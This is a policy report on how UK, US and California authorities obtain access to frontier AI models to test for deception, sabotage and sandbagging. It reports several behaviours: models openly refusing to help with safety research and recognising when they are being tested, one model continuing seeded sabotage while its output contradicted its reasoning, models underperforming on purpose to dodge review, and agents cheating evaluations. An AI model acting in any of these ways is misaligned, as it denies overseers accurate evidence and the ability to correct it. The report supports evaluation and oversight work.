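The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more detailed but gave Britain only a limited role. Signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text lists as evaluators independent third parties, the companies' "home governments", and other bodies that those governments consider appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States.

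In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum of understanding with each of these companies. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came in February, followed in July by DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and in December by DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). All three are "voluntary, not legally binding", and deal largely with public services, science and investment. They contain very little about testing:

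| Developer | Access | Confidentiality | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AISI and the company will "continue their research collaboration" | No terms | No terms |
| OpenAI | Cooperation "may include" a "new technical information sharing programme" | No terms | No terms |
| Google DeepMind | "priority technical access to its frontier models" | Terms on personal data only | No terms |

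Google's memorandum has the strongest wording of the three texts, but "priority" access could mean access before the public or only before other outsiders. It runs for 36 months, until about December 2028. None of the texts specifies which version of a model AISI may test, for how long, or whether AISI can see the model's raw reasoning.

Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so the companies may have made firmer promises elsewhere. The government has not published the terms on which AISI tests their models, so the public cannot tell whether a developer may block a finding or insist on seeing it first.

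AISI has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe the agreement's focus as foundational safety and security research. An agreement to publish joint research does not give AISI the right to publish its findings from testing a Google product.

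### What AISI has tested for deception and sabotage

AISI's most relevant published work on unreleased models concerns sabotage. In autumn 2025, Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI assigned the model safety research tasks as a coding assistant in a simulated AI company and checked whether it secretly damaged the work. The researchers varied how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. They ran the same test on other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

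Testing found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The two newest Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the safety research, but they did so openly, which is not deception. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. When asked directly, both could distinguish tests from real use, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

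In 2026 AISI extended the method to newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and an early version of Claude Opus 4.7. Again, no model began to sabotage the research unprompted. AISI then started each model partway through a task whose earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and in most of those its output did not match its reasoning. This mismatch is close to a finding of deception, although AISI had supplied the start of the sabotage. AISI needed access to the model's reasoning to make the comparison.

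AISI has also used reduced-safeguard versions, mainly to study misuse. In 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI helpful-only models, unreleased safeguard prototypes and the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous requests. AISI used these to look for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The same access would suit the early steps of a sandbagging test, but OpenAI did not grant it for that purpose.

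Most work on model internals has used models that researchers prepared themselves, as in AISI's sandbagging contest. AISI knows how to use activations and fine-tuning, but its published sabotage evaluations of unreleased commercial models rely on transcripts.

By October 2026, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Narayan said the aims were to identify risks early and test safeguards, and did not mention honesty.

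### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to all users of its free app. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and a fuller account of its safety tests on 28 April. The fuller account mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. It also told *TIME* that AISI had received the model only after the March release. In April, a Google product director had explained the missing safety report by calling the release "experimental".

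The parliamentarians had a good case on transparency. Signatories at Seoul had agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in their risk assessments, and Google took five months to name AISI. The parliamentarians' case on timing was weaker. The Seoul text does not require a company to give AISI anything before release, and the memorandum Google signed that December does not clearly require it either.

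### The interruption of September 2026

A year after the Gemini dispute, AISI lost access for a reason that had little to do with developers' preferences. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI did receive OpenAI's Astra model that week.

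The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, Stan (2026) reported on 25 September in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said this was "Because they’re American companies". The administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

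The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. An interruption of that length could easily use up all the time available for a pre-release test, since AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain access". This included talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. AISI therefore relied on diplomacy, which depended on the attention of senior people.

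### Arguments for and against relying on agreement

Agreement can provide access quickly. AISI was testing unreleased models well before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, and tested Astra in the week of its release. Four months after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office was still assessing replies to its requests for information.

Developers may also offer more help when they don't fear a fine. OpenAI showed AISI unfinished safeguards that an outside regulator might not have known to request. An engineer who trusts the testers can mention that an earlier checkpoint behaved oddly, whereas a company under investigation is more likely to answer through its lawyers. Such help matters for deception tests because they often depend on knowing how the developer trained the model.

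Reynolds's argument that a British law could make the country lose access to new models has some support. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The EU's stricter rules may partly explain the difference, but developers delayed or withheld releases in the UK even without a law on frontier AI there. AISI also lost access in September 2026, when there was no British testing law to object to.

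The drawbacks of relying on agreement appear mainly in difficult cases. A developer can choose when to give access, as Google did in 2025, or offer only a chat API when a sandbagging test needs fine-tuning. AISI has no legal remedy in either case. A company that suspects its model of deceiving evaluators has the most reason to delay, although it may also benefit most from expert help.

AISI also needs each company's consent to test its next model, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Jones reported that after Anthropic bypassed AISI, the Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with industry partners, including Anthropic. That may simply have been true. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to protect its access, but outsiders would struggle to detect this because the publication terms are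 secret.

On balance, agreement has so far produced more testing for deception and sabotage than compulsion has. A reserve statutory power would still have helped against Google's delay. It would have helped less in September 2026, when British and American officials would have given the same companies opposite instructions if Britain had used it.

### Powers of other British regulators

Three existing regulators can demand information, and in some cases tests, for purposes of their own.

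| Regulator | Statutory power | What it can require | Deception it might reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023, section 100 | Information; tests or demonstrations that officials watch remotely | A search chatbot that misleads children about self-harm |
| Information Commissioner | Data Protection Act 2018, sections 142 and 146 | Information; access to premises, documents and equipment | A chatbot that misleads people about its use of their data |
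| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, section 69; Consumer Rights Act 2015, Schedule 5 | Information; under section 69, specified tests or demonstrations by certain large technology companies | A sales assistant that invents a deadline for a discount |

Ofcom has the most useful testing power of the three. It can require a company to run a test and show it the results as they appear. For breaches of the Online Safety Act, it can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But it may use the testing power only for its online safety duties, which mainly concern illegal content and harm to children on services where users share content or search. The Act as passed in 2023 did not cover some one-to-one chatbots.

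The Information Commissioner can inspect how a company processes personal data, which the law requires to be accurate and fairly used. If a chatbot told users it had deleted their medical details when it had kept them, the Commissioner could compare its answers with the company's records. The Commissioner would probably have no grounds to act if a model lied about its hacking ability. A company that ignores a notice from the Commissioner can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

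Consumer law, which the CMA enforces, comes closest to a general rule against deception. It prohibits businesses from misleading customers, including through advertisements or chatbots. If a shop's chatbot told customers that a sale ended tonight when its instructions gave a date next week, the CMA could act on the false statement and its effect on customers without establishing what the model believed. The CMA's power to order tests under section 69 is narrower because it serves the regime for companies with "strategic market status". Google received that status for general search in October 2025, but the designation did not cover its Gemini assistant.

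None of these powers fits an unreleased model that hides a dangerous ability from evaluators. No customer has bought anything, the tests may involve no personal data, and the model is not yet part of an online service. A regulator could ask AISI's specialists to help design a test, but the test would still have to serve the regulator's own statutory purpose.

### Clauses to seek in an agreement

An institute that depends on consent can still ask for precise terms. For deception testing, these matter most:

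1. Model version. The developer provides the exact version it plans to release, under a fixed identifier, and a reduced-safeguard version of the same model. AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.5, and results from an early version may not hold for the final one.
2. Access depth. The agreement lists operations: reading raw reasoning and log-probabilities, fine-tuning copies, and reading and altering activations on the developer's servers. If the developer refuses one, it gives a written reason that the institute may publish.
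3. Time. The institute gets at least 20 working days before release, the period that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. For a release on Monday 1 March 2027, testing would have to begin by 1 February. If access comes late, the developer either postpones the release or accepts a public statement that the test was incomplete.
4. Notice of changes. The developer reports any further training, new filters or altered instructions before release and allows time to repeat the main tests. It also tells the institute within two working days if another government asks it to withhold the model.
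5. Confidentiality of the tests. The developer does not read, store or train on the institute's questions. The institute in turn protects trade secrets and withholds details that would help an attacker.
6. Right to publish. The institute may always publish the version tested, the dates, the depth of access and its conclusions. The developer has ten working days to request the removal of secrets or dangerous details, but it cannot veto a conclusion.

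The institute should also try to put these terms in a binding contract. Under English law, a promise usually binds only if each side gives something in return or the parties sign a formal deed, so AISI could offer its test results and security advice in exchange for access. A contract could not override an American export ban, such as the one Jones reports the US government imposed on an earlier generation of Mythos in the summer of 2026. But a contract might have made a difference that September, when the White House only made a request. A binding duty to AISI would have given the company a legal reason to decline.

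## Obtaining access by agreement in the United States

The American government also tests models by consent, though from a stronger position than Britain's, because most of the leading developers are American companies. CAISI has agreements with individual developers. A newer voluntary framework, which follows from an executive order of June 2026, covers testing for hacking ability and gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. For a little over a year there was also a legal duty to report test results.

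### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Wilfully ignoring such a demand can be a crime. The order applied the Act to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers had to tell the government about their training plans and security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

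The order is unusual among federal texts because it named deception. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model gave three examples of serious danger, including a model that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The reporting duty was narrower. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication. A developer that had not tested its model for honesty had no such results to report, and the order gave the government no access to the model.

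In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The power to demand information comes from the Act, so a later president could impose a similar duty if Congress keeps the relevant parts in force. Developers might then argue in court that a law about defence production does not justify routine reports on commercial software.

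### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some leading developers. The institute did publish two early sets of results with its British counterpart, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. Both covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but included no deception test.

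The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and focused it more closely on national security. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent body, said in its release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

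Press accounts differ on which partnerships CAISI renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes them as earlier deals with the same three companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies them as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's account seems more likely, because the release calls the partnerships "previously announced" and the institute had announced only those two. If so, CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026.

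The government has described the agreements in outline but has not published their text.

| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Evaluation before release, and further assessment afterwards | How much notice and testing time CAISI gets |
| Version | Developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether CAISI can insist on one, or on the exact release version |
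| Depth | Nothing beyond the removal of safeguards | Whether CAISI can see raw reasoning and log-probabilities, fine-tune, or read activations |
| Place and people | Testing in classified environments; evaluators from across government may take part | Which agencies receive the results |
| Volume | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased | Which models CAISI tested, and for what |
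| Publication | Nothing | Whether a developer can block or edit a finding |
| Refusal | The agreements are voluntary | How a developer may withdraw, and whether it must give reasons |

Forty evaluations since August 2024 works out to about two a month. NIST does not break the number down, so an "evaluation" might be a week of hacking tests on one model or a long study covering several dangers.

Access to model versions with reduced safeguards is the most useful of the public terms for deception testing. A sandbagging test also needs fine-tuning, and only the private text of the agreements shows whether CAISI may fine-tune the models.

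### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework through which developers could offer their models for review.

A "covered frontier model" is one that reaches a threshold on that benchmark. The order does not set the threshold or otherwise define the term. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, among others. NIST has a consulting role in the wider design, but the order does not name it among those the NSA director must consult on each decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity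 Order* (2026) draws attention to this choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body.

For a developer that takes part, the order describes these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
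3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order allows a review of at most 30 days, which contain only 20 to 22 working days. This is about the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. But the review comes before the release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does.

The order does not define "access", but it makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A limit on use could prevent evaluators who receive a model for hacking tests from also testing its honesty. Taking part is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

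Deception matters even in a framework that covers only hacking. If a model deliberately underperforms on the classified benchmark, it falls below the threshold, and the framework then gives its developer no reason to hand it over for the 30-day review. The framework could therefore miss the model most capable of hacking. The NSA may well check for this kind of underperformance, known as sandbagging, but the order does not require it to.

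### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, 62 days after Trump signed the order, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) described the framework in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* as a way to test models' hacking ability, and noted that it came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

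There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it would help attackers and could put it in training data, but they don't explain why the rules of participation have to be secret too. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, argued in September that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules, and that a government review of AI models requires public oversight. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there was no report of a release by early December.

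### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four parts, which deal with oversight of the companies rather than government testing. Each company is to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports.

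The controls must monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. Alignment usually means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended, so a fair reading would include whether the model deceives them. But the text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as the areas to monitor, so a company could satisfy most readers without running any honesty tests.

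The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. A good auditor could test whether a model can recognise the monitoring and behave well only while it is on, which is effectively a deception test. But the company chooses the auditor, and the accord does not entitle the government to the auditor's access or report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October, the task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

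The companies have since accepted deadlines. Each is to hire an external auditor, form its internal monitoring team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

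### Whether any of this covers deception

No published term of CAISI's agreements or of Executive Order 14409 mentions deception or honesty. The closest term in a current federal arrangement is "alignment" in the September accord, under which the companies and their auditors do the testing. The private text of CAISI's agreements may go further. The agreements allow "other research", which is broad enough to include a deception test if the developer agrees to one.

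Some of CAISI's published work comes close to deception and honesty testing. In late 2025 it described how AI agents had cheated in its own tests. Some looked up the answers to hacking challenges on the internet, and others satisfied a coding test's automatic grader without properly solving the problem. Evaluators who don't notice such cheating will overestimate what the model can do. But CAISI was concerned with whether the scores were valid, and a score can be invalid even if the model didn't know it was cheating, for example because nobody had told it not to search the web.

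CAISI could turn this into a deception test with little extra work by asking each agent how it reached its answer and comparing the reply with the recorded commands. If an agent copied a published solution but claimed to have done its own careful analysis, the transcript would show that the claim was false. Evaluators who run the agents themselves already have these transcripts, so the test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

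In September 2025, CAISI also compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives. This tested accuracy rather than deception, since a model that learned a false history from censored documents would fail without deceiving anyone. According to Nextgov/FCW's summary, CAISI's later work on DeepSeek likewise concerned accuracy, security and cost.

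Federal purchasing rules also use the language of honesty. A July 2025 order on "woke AI" tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and politically neutral. It covers whether answers are accurate and objective but, again, not what the model believes. Vendors can show compliance through documents, without disclosing model weights where practicable.

A purchasing contract might still be a useful way to obtain access. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency could reasonably conclude that a model that misleads its operators is not controllable, and refuse to buy a model unless its testers get fine-tuning access. The developer could decline the sale, so this is still access by agreement,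 but the agency can offer the purchase in return.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has compulsory powers of its own, but it cannot use them just to find out whether a model is safe.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions and file special reports, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that run companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, and asked, among other things, how they tested for harm to children. The FTC could use the same power to ask every large developer which deception tests it runs and what the results were. It would receive answers and documents, much as the European Commission does with a request for information.

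The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate suspected violations. A demand can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony. The FTC sent one to OpenAI in 2023, asking how the company dealt with false or harmful statements its products made about real people. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order is contempt.

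It is unclear whether the FTC could use such a demand to obtain a model. Its rules define electronic information broadly enough that a file of weights could arguably count. Courts generally enforce a demand if the subject is within the agency's authority and the material is reasonably relevant and not too burdensome to produce. A developer would object that test results are enough and that handing over its most valuable asset is a disproportionate burden. Neither power clearly allows the FTC to run its own experiments on the developer's servers, which most deception tests require.

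Consumer law's definition of deception also limits the FTC. The agency looks for a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It does not have to prove intent, and a model's beliefs are irrelevant. Suppose a company advertises an assistant that "never invents a source", but its internal tests show that the assistant invents one source in every 20. The FTC could demand those tests and act on the advertisement. If the model instead hid its hacking ability from evaluators, the FTC would first have to find a company claim to customers that the concealment made false, perhaps a published statement that the model had passed its safety tests, and the violation would be that claim rather than the concealment itself.

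### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the federal proposal that deals most directly with deception. The dangers it lists include "scheming behavior", which covers a system that deceives its operators by hiding its capabilities or objectives. The bill would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part. Developers who broke these rules would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. An evaluator with these powers could run almost every test in this report without the developer's permission.

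Other proposals are less direct. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which mainly addresses discrimination and would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July 2026, would cover transparency, assessment and security testing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November rather than a bill, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI as they do for nuclear materials and pathogens. The hazards would include loss of control. It would also place independent examiners inside AI companies, as in bank supervision. An examiner working there every day might hear that a model had behaved strangely in training, which no scheduled test before release would show. The proposal does not specify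 what examiners could do with the model itself.

Progress towards any of this looks unlikely. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed an earlier House task force's recommendations as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. According to the September accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If Congress codified only these steps, auditors would become compulsory, but government access to models would remain voluntary.

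### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into replacing them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried executive action. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and attach conditions to some broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

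One part of the order concerns honesty indirectly, by directing the FTC to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive customers if it requires the company's model to alter an accurate answer, for example to avoid unequal results between groups. The argument has obvious difficulties, because an agency's policy statement does not bind the courts and few state laws plainly require false answers.

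The order also singles out state laws that may violate the constitutional right to free speech by compelling developers to disclose information. Reporting duties such as California's could be challenged on that ground. If a challenge succeeded, no federal disclosure duty would replace them.

### Arguments over a voluntary, security-led scheme

Supporters of access by agreement can point to its speed. CAISI had completed its 40 evaluations before the EU could formally demand access, and the administration produced the NSA framework in about two months. The trade group BSA, which fought the EU's access rules, welcomed CAISI's voluntary role in the statement that Nextgov/FCW reported. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, described the September accord as in many ways a positive step but said it left questions open.

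Starting with tests of hacking also makes sense because AI agents had already broken into real companies, and because an evaluator can see whether a model got into a network, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure honesty. Classified testing also makes the questions less likely to end up in a later model's training data.

The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this has a strong reason to cooperate when the government makes a request. But such pressure has no published limits, and an order to stop serving customers does not give evaluators the tools to find out whether the model is lying.

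The main criticisms concern coverage. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also observes that federal policy has shifted from AI safety, including alignment with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Deception is among the safety concerns that now get less attention, and a model that persistently misleads its developer would not be a covered frontier model if its hacking skills were modest.

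The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. They also already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies involved. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

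This would clearly improve on a system in which one agency checks its own work, and it needs no new statute forcing developers to take part. It has two weaknesses for deception testing. The Federation of American Scientists chose these centres for their record in AI and cybersecurity, which need not include experience with lie detectors or hidden objectives. An extra assessor would also add time to a review that may last no more than 30 days.

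The assessors could still make a useful start within the existing framework. If the developer let them fine-tune a copy of the model, they could check whether the model had sandbagged on the benchmark. If fine-tuning raised the score sharply, the NSA would know not to trust the first result.

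## Learning about model deception from California's SB 53 disclosures

Unlike the federal testing schemes, which are voluntary, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mandatory for the developers it covers. Since January 2026 they have had to publish their safety procedures and report certain incidents, but the law gives no state body an express power to test a model. Its full text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides most of the state's work among three bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, the Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update certain definitions, and the Attorney General can sue. None of them may demand access to a model under SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot require a developer to answer follow-up questions about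 a report.

Legislators had considered stronger requirements than those in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

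### What the Attorney General could add

Attorney General Rob Bonta has investigative powers that predate SB 53. California's Government Code lets him subpoena documents, objects and testimony, and send written questions, when he investigates possible violations of the laws he enforces, without having to prove a violation first. If a company refuses, a court can order it to comply, provided the demand is specific enough and reasonably relevant to an inquiry his office is authorized to make. Bonta could therefore subpoena material that SB 53 alone doesn't oblige a company to hand over, such as the results of its sandbagging tests, the logs of an agent's work inside the company, and staff messages about them.

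A subpoena is less useful for testing because, like an FTC demand, it might cover a file of weights but does not clearly oblige a company to let officials run experiments. A lawsuit would help more, because California's rules of civil discovery let each side inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's relevant electronic information. If a developer stated publicly that its model had never sandbagged, and Bonta sued because he believed the statement was false, the model's behaviour would be evidence. He could then ask for an expert to fine-tune a copy on the developer's servers. The developer would probably object that this exposes trade secrets, and the judge could limit or refuse the test. Even if the judge allowed it, any result would come long after the model's release.

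When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he also signed a binding agreement with the company that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The committee's papers would be an obvious place to look for findings of deception. His office would need technical staff to understand them, and by February 2026 it was building an AI oversight unit, according to Hu and Dastin's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

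### Who is covered

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's 2023 order initially used the same threshold. By the approximation given earlier, training a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion word-pieces takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so its developer is covered. Later training also counts, so a model that first used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations exceeds the threshold if fine-tuning and other additions use another 0.3 × 10²⁶.

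A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that could reveal deception apply only to these companies.

The law encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. In August 2026, Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators that one of the models in the company's own breaches was not a frontier model, and raised the question of whether the threshold should be lower (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, hearing transcript).

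### The duties and what they can reveal

Nearly every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

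| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow procedures for managing catastrophic risk; review them every year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Publish basic facts at release; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
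| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovery; if death or serious injury is imminent, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |
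| Truthful statements | All frontier developers; more from large ones | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following their framework |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; more from large ones | Do not silence or punish certain employees; large developers also provide an anonymous internal channel |

The framework must explain how the company handles risks from internal use of its models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That risk is hard to cover well without discussing deception, but SB 53 does not set a standard for deception tests. One company might promise to fine-tune every major model to check for sandbagging, while another might rely on ordinary benchmark scores.

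The results of such tests are most likely to appear in the transparency report. Companies may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. The Attorney General would therefore know what to ask for and that it still exists.

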